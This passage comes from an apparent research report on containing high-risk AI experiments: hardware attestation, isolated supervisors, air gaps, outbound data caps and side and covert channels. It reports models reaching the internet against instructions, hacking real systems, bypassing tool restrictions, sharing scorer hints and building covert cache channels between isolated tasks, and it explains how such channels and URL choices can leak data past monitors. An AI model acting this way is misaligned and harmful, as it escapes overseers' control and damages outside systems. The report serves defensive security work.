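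Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the covered model could send out only a general plan, which a weaker model on the wider network would carry out, so that less data leaves the enclave. This could also make some experiments safer, because the stronger model would no longer write the code that runs. It wouldn't work for a hacking test, which is meant to show what the stronger model can do.

### Signed code, tamper protection and attestation

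Developers train and run large models on *accelerators*, chips built for the arithmetic these models require, such as NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs). An ordinary computer, called the host, sends work to the accelerators and can normally read their memory, which holds the model's weights. Anyone who takes over the host can therefore copy the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that protect the weights even when an attacker controls the host.

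In this design, the manufacturer builds a secret key into each accelerator. When the accelerator starts, it checks that its built-in software, or firmware, carries the manufacturer's signature. It then calculates a digital fingerprint of what it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with its secret key. A computer elsewhere compares the fingerprint with the expected value and sends the encrypted weights only if they match. This exchange is called *attestation*.

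The accelerator must block the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting anything, and it must encrypt the results before restoring that access. Data sent between accelerators also stays encrypted. The accelerator may run only signed code, including even the small routines that perform single steps of the calculation.

An attacker who controls the host could leak data by running approved routines in an unusual order, even if none of them would leak data alone. The accelerator could prevent this by accepting only approved sequences. Alternatively, the developer could merge the routines into larger blocks and verify that these leak nothing, alone or in combination. Merging does not require the chipmaker's help, but it makes the software more complicated.

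The weights have to be unencrypted while the accelerator calculates with them, so a thief could try to open the chip and read them. The draft therefore requires tamper protection around the processing cores and the memory, which could, for example, erase the data when it detects an intrusion. An attacker might also alter a chip before delivery, so chipmakers have to protect the design and manufacturing stages. The developer tests a sample of accelerators before accepting them and inspects critical hardware, for instance with X-rays and electrical tests.

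These measures are useful against thieves but provide almost no evidence of how a model will behave. Signatures and attestation verify the software that runs the model, and a deceptive model can pass the same checks as an honest one while running on the same signed software and accelerator.

### Confidential computing

A developer that keeps its machines in its own guarded building controls who can physically access them. Many developers rent machines instead, and *confidential computing* is meant to protect their data from the machines' operators. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from the rest. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware encrypts the memory with keys that the host's operating system never has. NVIDIA extends this protection to its GPUs by encrypting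 the link between the processor and the GPU. Its Blackwell generation also encrypts the links between GPUs. The GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds.

Models run only slightly slower. *From Models to Services* (2026) puts the slowdown on Hopper, NVIDIA's previous generation of GPUs, at under 7% for most queries and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Training might slow down more because its GPUs exchange data constantly. On the H100, a Hopper chip, links between GPUs have no encryption, so protected traffic has to go through the host instead, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025).

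Current products fall well short of what Thiergart and colleagues require:

| Requirement in the SL5 draft | Current commercial accelerators |
|---|---|
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Missing on the H100, present on Blackwell |
| The accelerator itself controls who can read its memory | On Blackwell, this depends on a trusted environment in the host's main processor |
| The accelerator itself checks that code is signed | Blackwell has the same dependence |
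| Protection against physical attacks on the chip | Manufacturers exclude physical attacks from what they promise to stop |
| Protection against harmful combinations of approved routines | None |

An accelerator's dependence on the main processor is a design choice. A white paper by Anthropic distinguishes accelerators that have their own trusted environment from those that use the main processor's through a secure bridge. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes NVIDIA's design, in which a protected virtual machine on the main processor can fully configure the GPU. An attacker who takes over that virtual machine can also reach the GPU.

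Google's TPUs did not support confidential computing, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter post by elsiejang1 from around the end of 2025, and Anthropic was training and running models on TPUs as well as on Amazon and NVIDIA chips. If a developer moves the same weights between different kinds of chip, the weights are only as secure as they are on the least secure chip.

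The exclusion of physical attacks matters most to tenants. In a developer's own Red Zone, mantraps and escorts help to fill this gap by keeping strangers from being alone with the chip. A tenant in someone else's data centre has the chip's protection without the guarded room. Attestation may also be unavailable to anyone who uses a model as an online service. *From Models to Services* notes that the customer can neither switch on the protection nor check it unless the provider allows this. An outside tester using such a service would have to take the provider's word for what is running.

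Still, security specialists think the technology is worth improving. When Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and research to rank priorities for AI security by importance, confidential computing came fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights came eighth.

Confidential computing can make containment harder, however, because it hides a program from the people who operate the machine. If that program is an agent under test, the operators can no longer monitor its memory. Containing an agent requires a supervisor that can see and control what the agent does while staying out of its reach.

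### Separate hardware for the supervisor

On an ordinary server, a program called a *hypervisor* runs the virtual machines and controls which resources each can use. It usually shares processor cores and memory with them. A flaw in the hypervisor can therefore let a program escape its virtual machine, and traces the hypervisor leaves in shared parts of the processor can reveal how it works.

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes computers in which some processor cores run only the model's code and others run only the hypervisor. Each group of cores has its own memory. Most designs rely on software or settings to keep a program out of the hypervisor's memory, but in this one no wiring leads there from the model's cores.

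The hypervisor's cores control the cores that run the model, but not the reverse. They can pause a model core, read and change its contents, or switch it off. They can also prevent the model from adding new executable code to its memory. To use a network card, disk or GPU, the model must write a request into a small area of shared memory. A hypervisor core examines the request and carries it out if it looks reasonable. Because the hypervisor has so little to do, its designers could keep it small enough to prove mathematically that it is free of certain kinds of error.

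The machine must also pass attestation, which confirms that it is a genuine Guillotine system, before administrators load a model onto it. Inspectors visit regularly to check for tampering and added hardware, since a model might persuade a technician to install something.

Mickens and colleagues define six levels of isolation. The model works normally at the first level and with extra restrictions at the second. At the third, it loses access to all devices, but its cores stay powered so that the hypervisor can examine them. At the fourth, the system switches everything off and physically disconnects the network and power cables. At the fifth, it damages the cables so that someone has to replace them, and at the sixth, it destroys the machines by fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse.

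Seven administrators control these levels. Tightening the isolation takes three votes, and loosening it takes five. The hypervisor can tighten it on its own but cannot loosen it. The hypervisor and the administrators' console exchange regular signals, and if either stops receiving them, the system goes offline.

This bias towards stopping would have helped in OpenAI's September incident, when staff hesitated to end the run. But people still have to recognise the danger, and the on-call staff who let the June run continue probably would not have voted to cut the cables.

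*Guillotine* is a design paper, and Mickens and colleagues report no prototype. Nobody knows how much the design would slow down a large model when every GPU request must pass through a hypervisor core. The design is also meant for running finished models, not training them. Some high-risk experiments would break its rules. For example, an agent in a hacking test constantly builds and runs new programs, which the design's ban on new executable code is supposed to prevent. Those programs would need a separate machine, much like the confined machines in the SL5 draft.

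*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) requires new firmware but no new processor. It uses confidential computing to put the agent in one protected virtual machine and its supervisor in another, so that the hardware separates the two from each other and from the host. The agent's machine has no network connection or disk of its own. It must send every request to the supervisor, which checks the request against a list of rules and keeps the passwords. The rules still apply if the agent takes over its own operating system.

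Abdollahi and colleagues built a prototype for Arm processors and measured its speed on a small development board. Data transfer between the two machines was 51% to 70% slower than when both parts ran in one virtual machine. They expect this to have little effect on typical agent tasks, which seems plausible for an agent that mostly sends short commands. They have not yet adapted the design to Intel or AMD servers, which would require those companies' cooperation.

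Airlock's guarantees do not cover physical attacks or every covert channel. They also do not cover an agent that misuses a service it is allowed to contact, as OpenAI's agents did with the package service. Airlock would have kept the supervisor's own rules and passwords safe, but it might not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face if those rules had permitted the package service.

### When developers could have this protection

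The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch on SL5 protection within six months of deciding to. The buildings, accelerators and vetted staff would have to be ready beforehand. Accelerators are a particular problem because a chipmaker has to include the security features before it finalises the design. A customer who asks afterwards has to wait for a later generation of chips.

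Gekker and colleagues are less optimistic. They estimate that a developer could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money, but that SL5 would take at least five years and active support from national security agencies. They published in July 2026, which puts SL5 in 2031 at the earliest. The two dates are not quite comparable, because the task force's is a target that assumes preparation starts now. That target is more likely to be missed than met early, however, because it depends on so many outside suppliers.

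Government help might shorten the wait. Gekker and colleagues argue that companies will not pay for SL5 on their own, because each extra layer costs more while much of the benefit goes to the country as a whole. They suggest, for example, using the US Department of Energy's secure sites. Some of the group work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that it could profit from their recommendations. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, likewise want Washington to treat the security of AI laboratories as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

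Thiergart and colleagues expect SL5 to be used mainly by a laboratory whose models can do nearly all of its AI research. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, models will probably reach that point before SL5 exists if developers continue on their present path. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that developers who might one day need the highest levels of protection start planning buildings, vetting programmes and supplier checks now.

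Laboratories that run dangerous tests today can still adopt parts of the draft that don't require a new generation of chips, such as separate machines, a locked room, two-person approval and signed software around the weights. Hacking tests are the easiest place to start. They use an existing model, so they need far fewer accelerators than a large training run, and a laboratory could fit the hardware into one secured room.

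Even a finished SL5 site would be designed mainly to stop people. The draft still lacks measures specific to misaligned models, though Thiergart and colleagues expect later versions to address them more directly. Some defences against spies, such as the air gap and limited privileges, also work against these models because they restrict any program, whoever wrote it. Mantraps, interviews and background checks help much less, because a covered model is already inside the enclave. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that no system can contain a superintelligent model indefinitely, and that strong containment could only give people time to find better solutions.

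The most useful addition to the present draft for high-risk experiments would be detailed rules for the confined machines outside the enclaves. These rules could specify when an experiment needs its own physical computer, which services it may share with other experiments, and who must stop it after an alert. OpenAI's failures in 2026 involved shared services and slow decisions to stop, and the draft has few rules about either.

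## Separate networks and limits on outgoing data

Even an experiment on its own hardware usually needs a network. A large training run connects thousands of accelerators, and agents need software, data and something to work on. How far a mistake can spread depends mainly on how that network connects to other systems.

### Firewalls, blocked cloud networks and air gaps

A *firewalled network* connects to the internet through a device that checks traffic against a list of rules. For example, the developer can allow downloads from one approved site and block everything else. The connection stays live, so one wrong rule can let data leave the network.

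A developer that rents machines from a cloud provider can put them on a private network with all outbound traffic blocked. The network exists only as settings in the provider's software, so an engineer with the right permissions can accidentally remove the block from anywhere in seconds. The machines also need supporting services that store files, check passwords or look up addresses, and one of those services may have its own route to the internet. Constantin reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (2026) that the model in OpenAI's September incident got online through a badly configured DNS server, which translates web names into numerical addresses.

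An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet, so a wrong setting can't open one. A mistake inside the network may let experiments reach each other, but they can reach the internet only if someone does something physical, such as plugging in a cable or bringing in a phone.

| Network | What blocks outgoing traffic | Effect of a wrong setting | What still gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewalled | Rules on a live connection | Opens a path to the internet at once | Whatever the rules allow |
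| Cloud network with outbound traffic blocked | Settings in the provider's software | Opens a path directly, or through a supporting service | Traffic to supporting services |
| Air gap | The absence of a connection | Can connect experiments to each other, but not to the internet | Whatever people carry or remember |

A wrong software setting usually produces no warning. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking tests in which Claude, the company's model, gained unauthorised access to real systems. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had put it online. One incident occurred in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find the transcripts until August, after its first search had missed them. OpenAI reported a similar mistake at Irregular, where a target's invented name happened to match a real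 domain. On an air-gapped network, a request to that name would have failed harmlessly.

A developer can catch some of these mistakes by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment before every run. The NIST catalogue behind the SL5 draft calls for regular tests of whether data can get out, at intervals each organisation chooses. But these tests cover only the routes testers think of, and OpenAI's engineers had overlooked the route that mattered in September.

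### Bringing data in

An air-gapped laboratory still needs software, training data and other material from outside. Thiergart and colleagues send all of it through a *staging area*, a set of machines physically separate from the internal ones:

1. Outside data arrives in the staging area and stays there.
2. Detection software looks for content designed to attack an AI system. It checks everything that a model might read, including code, images and configuration files.
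3. Data that passes moves to the internal network. Anything that fails goes into quarantine.
4. People review the quarantined data, or a sample of it, and decide whether to admit it.

An ordinary virus scanner would miss much of this content. An attacker might plant training examples that make the model misbehave when a certain phrase appears, or add a code comment to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the program. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available defences are not good enough against sophisticated attackers and want developers to fund research into better ones.

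Human review does not fill this gap. The draft's detailed rules require people to check only data that the software has flagged or could not handle, so a poisoned file that fools the software enters the training set without anyone checking it. People could not read all the data. At 250 words a minute, one person reads about 30 million words in a working year, so a training set of three trillion words would take 100,000 people a year. A developer could at least have people check a random sample of the data that passed, to get a rough idea of how much the software misses.

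Under the draft, the developer also records which version of the detector screened each file, so that it can rescreen old files once detection improves. By then a model may already have been trained on those files, and the developer would have to decide whether to retrain it.

A staging area also helps when the experiment itself is the danger, because staff can use it to load software packages in advance instead of relying on a package service like OpenAI's.

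### One-way links, gates and drives

A *data diode* is a hardware link that lets data flow in one direction only. In a typical optical design, the sending side has a light source but no detector, the receiving side has a detector but no light source, and a glass fibre connects them. No software change can reverse the flow, because the necessary parts are missing.

The sender therefore never gets a reply. Most internet connections rely on replies to confirm that data has arrived, so a diode system has to send extra copies or error-correcting data instead. This is manageable for files and logs, but it rules out interactive use, such as a researcher operating the inside machines remotely.

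The protection a diode provides depends on its direction. An inward diode lets software and data in but nothing out. An outward diode lets results out and blocks commands from outside. It would also make it much harder for an agent to hack an outside system, because the agent would never see a response to anything it sent. But an outward diode does not prevent theft of the model's weights, which can leave through it just as test results do. A laboratory that installs one diode in each direction has recreated a two-way connection, and its safety then depends on the checks at each end.

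A *rate-limited gate* lets data out only slowly. Thiergart and colleagues put one at the edge of each weight enclave, the inner network that holds the weights. The limit is set in hardware, so an intruder who controls all the software inside cannot raise it. The developer should also count the data going out and check it for hidden messages, but the limit is there in case those checks fail.

Data too large for the gate leaves on encrypted drives. A 20-terabyte drive that takes an hour to cross a city moves data at an average of about 44 gigabits per second, and it could hold 20 copies of a one-terabyte model. The cap on the gate therefore protects the weights only if the laboratory controls drives just as tightly. Encryption protects a stolen drive only if the thief doesn't also have the key, so the laboratory needs different people to handle drives and keys. Drives can also carry malware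 in, a familiar problem on classified networks.

### How the cap protects large models

The shortest time in which a thief can copy the weights through the gate is

T = S / R

where S is the size of the weights in bits and R is the permitted rate in bits per second. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 8 × 10¹² bits.

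| Permitted rate | Time to copy out the weights |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s) | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s) | 93 days |
| 10 kilobits per second (kbit/s) | 25 years |

These times assume that the thief can use the gate's full bandwidth and that nobody notices. At 1 Gbit/s, the theft could be over before the next shift arrives. At 1 Mbit/s, the security team has three months to notice, but if it doesn't, the thief gets a model that is probably still valuable. At 10 kbit/s, the model will be obsolete long before the copy is complete.

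Thiergart and colleagues say the rate should depend on the size of the model and the expected attacker, but they leave the exact threshold as an open question. R, the cap on outgoing data, also has to include every route out of the enclave. A laboratory with ten gates of 1 Mbit/s each has a total cap of 10 Mbit/s, and a thief who can use all of them needs only nine days to copy out the model.

### When legitimate output is too large

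The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave, an assumption Thiergart and colleagues state. If legitimate work requires sending out L bits per second, the developer cannot set R below L, so the cap can protect the weights for at most S / L.

For a model that writes text, L is easy to estimate. Suppose each agent produces 50 tokens per second, and each token is about four eight-bit characters. One agent then needs 1,600 bits per second, so a gate of 10 kbit/s could serve only six agents. A thousand agents would need 1.6 Mbit/s, and at that rate a thief could copy the trillion-parameter model in 58 days. A thousand agents is realistic, since about 1,200 used OpenAI's July message board.

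The developer can lower L by sending out less data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, combining many results into a summary, and moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. If nine-tenths of the text is reasoning, removing it allows ten times as many agents or extends the 58 days to about 19 months. Any monitor that reads the reasoning would then have to run inside the enclave.

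Smaller models are harder to protect this way. A model with seven billion parameters at one byte each would take 65 days to copy at 10 kbit/s, and less than 16 hours at 1 Mbit/s. Compression also shortens the time, but this may not matter much for a large model. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of eight cuts the 25 years to about 13, which is still far too long for a thief.

However, a thief may not need all the weights. Researchers often start an experiment from a model that anyone can download and train only a small set of added parameters. If the experiment adds 100 million parameters at two bytes each, a thief could copy them in less than two days at 10 kbit/s and download the rest. This matters especially for high-risk experiments, because the added parameters may be what makes the model dangerous.

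The thief could also collect the model's answers and train another model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. A cap slows this down but cannot prevent it, because the stolen material is the model's legitimate output. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues count outputs among the things a developer must protect. They also say a developer needs other controls wherever the assumption about size fails.

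### Short secrets and short commands

The cap is practically useless for short secrets. A new training idea might fit in 300 characters, or 2,400 bits. To delay its leak for a year, the laboratory would have to limit the gate to about one bit every 3.7 hours, which would leave no useful output.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartmentalisation, which means restricting each piece of knowledge to the people who need it and limiting where the complete idea can be found. They identify 44 ways to obtain such ideas and propose five security levels, each matched to a stronger attacker than the last. The first two levels mostly extend ordinary company security. The third adds formal classification, separate network segments and measures against disloyal staff. The top two may require isolated buildings and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of their measures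 might need government help and years of preparation.

Dividing staff into compartments that cannot discuss their work with each other hinders research, because people are slower to spot mistakes and more likely to repeat each other's efforts. Thiergart objected to compartments partly for this reason in her 2025 talk. The objection is weaker for a single high-risk experiment than for a whole company. In a hacking test, a handful of people could read the full transcripts while everyone else received only the scores, and most research would continue as before.

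Harmful actions also need very little data. A 500-character command takes less than half a second to send at 10 kbit/s, and one command can delete a database or start a program on someone else's server. Slowing the connection further would delay a long attack, but an agent could still carry it out. The laboratory has to check what each message does or make sure that the gate doesn't connect to anything an agent could damage. In the SL5 draft, the outer air gap serves the second purpose, because the gate connects to the company's wider network and not to the internet.

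### Training across several sites

A developer may want to train one model in several data centres because no single site has enough power or chips. In the usual approach, each site has a copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data. The sites regularly exchange updates to the weights. Each update has one number for each weight, so it is about as large as the model.

Training a model across several sites conflicts with the cap on outgoing data. Even if the sites exchanged updates only once a day, a link would have to carry 8 × 10¹² bits in 24 hours, or about 93 Mbit/s. A thief with control of the link could copy the whole model in the same 24 hours. Ordinary training exchanges updates far more often and needs a much faster link. Compressing the updates a hundredfold would reduce the required rate for a daily exchange to 0.93 Mbit/s, and the theft would then take 100 days,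 but the training would have to tolerate both the compression and the long gaps between exchanges.

The alternative is to carry the updates on drives, and Thiergart and colleagues mention reinforcement learning with one such exchange a day as a speculative possibility. Reinforcement learning may suit infrequent exchanges better than other training does, because much of the computing goes into producing attempts, which each site can do alone. But the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and a late courier delays every site. A developer that can fit its training into one building avoids these problems, which is another reason to keep high-risk experiments small.

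Outside the enclaves, each encrypted link between distant sites, which may include city offices, needs at least two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. The devices must meet FIPS 140-3 Level 3, a demanding US government standard. The National Security Agency certifies stronger devices, but only governments and their contractors can get them. Traffic from a weight enclave also needs hardened conduit with alarms when it leaves the guarded area, which is practical between neighbouring buildings but largely impractical across a continent.

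Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether even several encryption devices in a row can secure a long-distance link against a leading state. Using two suppliers does not help if both rely on the same flawed algorithm. Researchers have broken widely used algorithms before, including MD5 and SHA-1, which were used to detect altered data. An attacker can also record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it after someone finds a weakness. If long-distance links turn out to be unsafe, laboratories will have to carry data between sites on drives, and researchers in city offices may have to move closer to the machines.

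### Stored copies of the web

Agents that learn to search and browse need a web to practise on. OpenAI now uses a stored one for all reinforcement learning on its frontier models. The company saves a large number of web pages and indexes them, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026). When a model searches, it gets results from this index, and when it opens a result, it gets the saved page. The content may be real, but no request goes to the original site.

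OpenAI made the change after the September incident, which had led it to pause its most advanced training for 11 days. Constantin reports that the rule will stay until better safeguards are in place.

An agent that can read live pages can leak a secret without submitting anything. It can write the secret into a web address and request that address, which whoever runs the site will see. OpenAI makes this much harder in its products by automatically opening only addresses that an independent web crawler has already found in public. But an agent can still send information through its choice of address. If a site has 1,000 public pages, the agent can send the site's owner up to ten bits with each request. Stored pages prevent this because the owner sees no request.

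Stored pages also make training more consistent, since every attempt at a task uses the same material. The developer can screen the pages once, in a staging area, for hidden instructions aimed at AI models, whereas someone could add such instructions to the live web at any time.

Saved web pages are less realistic than the live web. They don't change, so a model cannot practise following the news or checking whether a shop still has an item. Most also lose the functions that ran on the original site's servers, such as processing orders or logging in users. A laboratory can recover some of these functions by running its own working websites. According to the Chinese news site iFeng (凤凰网), WebArena, an independent research project, offers a shopping site, a forum and a platform for software projects that researchers can install on their own machines. Its scoring software can check whether an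 agent completed a task, for example by looking for a new software project on the site.

Gaps in the collection could also cause safety problems, since OpenAI's model went looking for another route in September because its search tool was useless. Developers should therefore check that the stored pages contain enough to complete each task, and remove any tasks that can't be completed with them.

Hacking tests lose the most realism when internet access is removed. A source told Axios that the testers involved in several of this year's incidents had allowed access to get a realistic picture of what the models could do (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). Real attackers look up newly published flaws, download tools and create accounts. A laboratory can store the documents and tools in advance, but it cannot easily imitate the people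 an attacker would try to deceive. A low score in an offline test is therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe than the same score with live access. Even so, live access is no longer standard in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, as it was at the time of the institute's July incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

### What stays connected

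OpenAI's training environment is offline for the model but not air-gapped. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says the environment still needs outside connections to collect performance measurements, record logs and check access permissions. Firewalls and access rules are supposed to prevent anything else from using these connections, even if a model takes over the server it runs on.

Some of these connections look replaceable. Measurements and logs only have to travel outward, so a data diode could carry them. An agent might still hide information in this data, but it would receive no replies, so it could not browse the web or work its way through someone else's system. Identity checks require a reply, but the developer could put a separate identity service inside the isolated network and update it by hand. This would require more equipment and staff work. OpenAI's current arrangement is easier to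 run, but it depends on the company getting every firewall rule right.

Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations on October 9, two weeks before OpenAI described its stored web. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the behaviour behind the decision. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and bypassed restrictions on data and on its own browsing tool. Anthropic considers the real-world effects minimal. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the tasks included ordinary web searches and data collection, which is a reason to cut access for all evaluations, not only hacking tests.

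According to the summary, the cut will last until Anthropic has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. Anthropic also thinks it might have avoided some failures by telling the model clearly what its target was, what it could do and where the network boundary was. Clear instructions take little effort and are worth giving, but they only help if the model follows them.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the British incident, in which the testers had deliberately given Claude internet access, from the earlier ones, in which a mistake had left the connection open. A ban on live access would have prevented the British incident but not the earlier ones, because the testers in those cases already believed that the environments were offline.

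## Side channels and covert channels

A computer with no network connection still affects the things around it. It draws power, gives off heat, sound and radio waves, and slows down other programs that use the same memory. Anyone who can measure these effects can learn something about what the computer is doing. Firewalls and air gaps don't prevent this, because they only control network traffic.

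A *side channel* leaks information by accident, as when an outsider draws conclusions from how long a program takes to do its normal work or how much power it uses. A *covert channel* relies on the same effects, but a program inside the boundary produces them deliberately to send a message, as in Lampson's confinement problem. *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction between signals that a machine gives off naturally and signals that malware controls.

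A side channel needs only an outside observer, such as another workload on the same machine, so it can leak data from an AI experiment even when nothing inside it is malicious. A covert channel also needs a sender inside the experiment, which could be malware or the agent under test.

### Slow channels and short secrets

Most of these channels are slow. At 1,000 bits per second, a trillion-parameter model of 8 × 10¹² bits would take about 250 years to copy out. But a 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second, and a 300-character message 2.4 seconds.

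A thief with a leaked key can still get the laboratory's weights by stealing one of the encrypted drives that carry them between buildings. The cap on the enclave's gate does not prevent this. A laboratory can limit the damage by using a different key for each drive.

### Shared processors, memory and accelerators

Data-centre operators often divide one machine among several tenants. Software stops each tenant from reading the others' data, but their programs still compete for the same hardware, so each can detect when another is busy.

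Han and Talbot (2026), in *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, studied programs that share a single GPU through an NVIDIA feature called Multi-Process Service. Two cooperating programs could pass data at 20 megabits per second on the V100, an older chip, and at 44 on the more recent H100. At the H100's rate, leaking the trillion-parameter model would take only about two days. Han and Talbot also recovered a complete 128-bit encryption key by timing the GPU while it encrypted data. Sharing a GPU also exposes an experiment to sabotage, since one program could make another's calculation up to 750 times slower.

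*NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) tested separate GPUs joined by NVIDIA's high-speed link. The researchers built a covert channel that carried more than 70 kilobits per second, with errors in 4.78% of the bits. They also used the link as a side channel to tell which of 18 applications was running, and found some leakage between virtual machines on Google's commercial cloud.

*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which cooperating tenants on separate GPUs could exchange 20 bits per second almost without error. The GPUs had no direct link and shared only the server's main memory and the controller that manages it.

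| What the two programs share | Highest measured rate | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for 8 × 10¹² bits of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU (Han and Talbot) | 44 Mbit/s | 6 microseconds | 2 days |
| A direct link between GPUs (Zhang and colleagues) | 70 kbit/s | 4 milliseconds | 3.6 years |
| The server's main memory (Song and colleagues) | 20 bit/s | 13 seconds | 12,700 years |

The experiments used different equipment, so the rates are only roughly comparable, but the rate falls by a factor of more than 600 when the programs run on separate GPUs, and by another factor of 3,500 when those GPUs also have no direct link. A laboratory that can't afford its own building can therefore remove most of this risk by renting whole servers.

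Dividing a GPU into fixed partitions, which NVIDIA sells as Multi-Instance GPU, is a weaker remedy. *PAGE404* (2026) cites a study from the same year, Migraine, that describes practical side-channel attacks on Multi-Instance GPU.

Song and colleagues also eavesdropped on a neighbour who was not cooperating. The attacker was an ordinary tenant with no administrator rights, and it never accessed the neighbour's data. It estimated the lengths of a language model's answers and ranked them almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. It could also tell whether the model had refused a request, with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.955, where guessing would score 0.5. A neighbour of a high-risk experiment could learn when tests ran and roughly how much the model wrote, but not what it wrote.

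This spying worked on about two-thirds of the model processes it had not seen before, and it could detect refusals only from models whose refusals are shorter than their answers. It also needed the model to send data to main memory continuously. The leak was too weak to use in a production system whose traffic came in bursts.

Song and colleagues tested two defences, and with either one the spy did no better than guessing. The operator can place tenants on different memory controllers, which cut the measured delay from hundreds of nanoseconds to less than one. The neighbour can instead even out its memory use so that busy and quiet periods look alike, much as Lampson proposed with masking. Switching off the hardware that translates memory addresses for the GPU also removed the signal, but that hardware restricts which memory a GPU can reach, so switching it off would do more harm than good.

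### Tasks that share a machine

Exclusive hardware removes these leaks between tenants because no other tenant runs programs on the machine. It doesn't remove them between tasks in the same experiment. A training run puts many tasks on each server, so a sender and receiver can still share a server even if the developer owns every machine in the building.

In its 2026 red-teaming, OpenAI had its own models attack its training environment and found that supposedly isolated tasks could signal to each other through shared components. Most of these channels were slow and hard to use, according to 机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026). Most of the tests also told the agents which kind of channel to try or supplied a way to use it. The results therefore show that the models can use such channels when asked, but are little evidence of whether they would do so unprompted. Tom's Hardware's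 *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* adds that network monitoring would miss such an exchange, since nothing travels over the network.

Signalling between tasks can ruin an experiment even though no data leaves the building. If hints spread, a test of 50 tasks no longer gives 50 independent results. The agents in OpenAI's July incident used their message board to share what they had learned about the automatic scorer. At 20 bits per second, a 300-character hint would take two minutes to send, which is short for an agent that works for hours.

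Signaling between tasks on the same server is more dangerous when the tasks have different permissions. Suppose one task handles a secret and has no outside connection, while another may contact an approved website. If the two can signal each other, the secret can leave through the approved connection. Laboratories should therefore put tasks on the same machine only if they would allow those tasks to communicate.

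Giving every task its own computer would solve the problem, but a large training run may have thousands of tasks under way at once. A hacking test is much smaller, and a laboratory could run its tasks one at a time on a single machine. It would have to clear the machine between tasks, because a processor keeps traces of earlier work. Guillotine, a design by Mickens and colleagues, gives the model and its supervisor separate cores and lets the supervisor wipe these traces so that the model can't leave messages for itself.

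### Attacks on confidential-computing hardware

In 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail and Battering RAM, two practical attacks on the memory encryption behind confidential computing. Both require someone to install a device inside the machine, next to its main memory, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026).

Both attacks also exploit the fact that, as long as the encryption key stays the same, the processor always encrypts identical data at the same memory address in the same way. An observer who can't decrypt the data can still see when a value repeats or changes, and can sometimes work out secrets from that. A version of Intel's SGX for consumer computers resisted this kind of attack because its encryption varied with every write.

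The damage can extend beyond the data in one program. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) explains that attackers used TEE.fail to extract a key that supports attestation on TDX, Intel's system for protected virtual machines. They also bypassed a defence in SEV-SNP, AMD's equivalent. An attacker with the right key could make an unsafe machine pass attestation, and the developer would then send it the weights.

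Cost is not much of a barrier, since the full title of the Battering RAM paper, listed in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), calls the attack "low-cost". *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites a third attack from the same year, WireTap, which broke SGX on servers in a similar way.

A full repair needs a new memory-encryption engine inside the processor, so a software update can't fix chips already in use. AMD has introduced defences against some of these weaknesses. Until better chips arrive, the main protection is to keep strangers away from the machine, and *TEE Anchor* notes that tightly guarded data centres resist such attacks better. A tenant must still trust the operator's guards and technicians.

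Guards cannot stop an attack that uses only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes one that took control of the small security processor inside AMD's EPYC Milan chips, then extracted the root secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. The paper demonstrates the attack on only one generation of processors, but it shows why a developer should check exactly which chips it is renting and not accept "confidential computing" as a sufficient description.

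### Radio, sound, light and heat

Exclusive hardware does not stop a machine from emitting signals into the room. Electric currents produce radio waves, fans and power supplies make noise, indicator lights blink, and processors warm up when they work harder. For nearly three decades, researchers have tested whether malware on an air-gapped computer could use these effects to send data to a nearby receiver.

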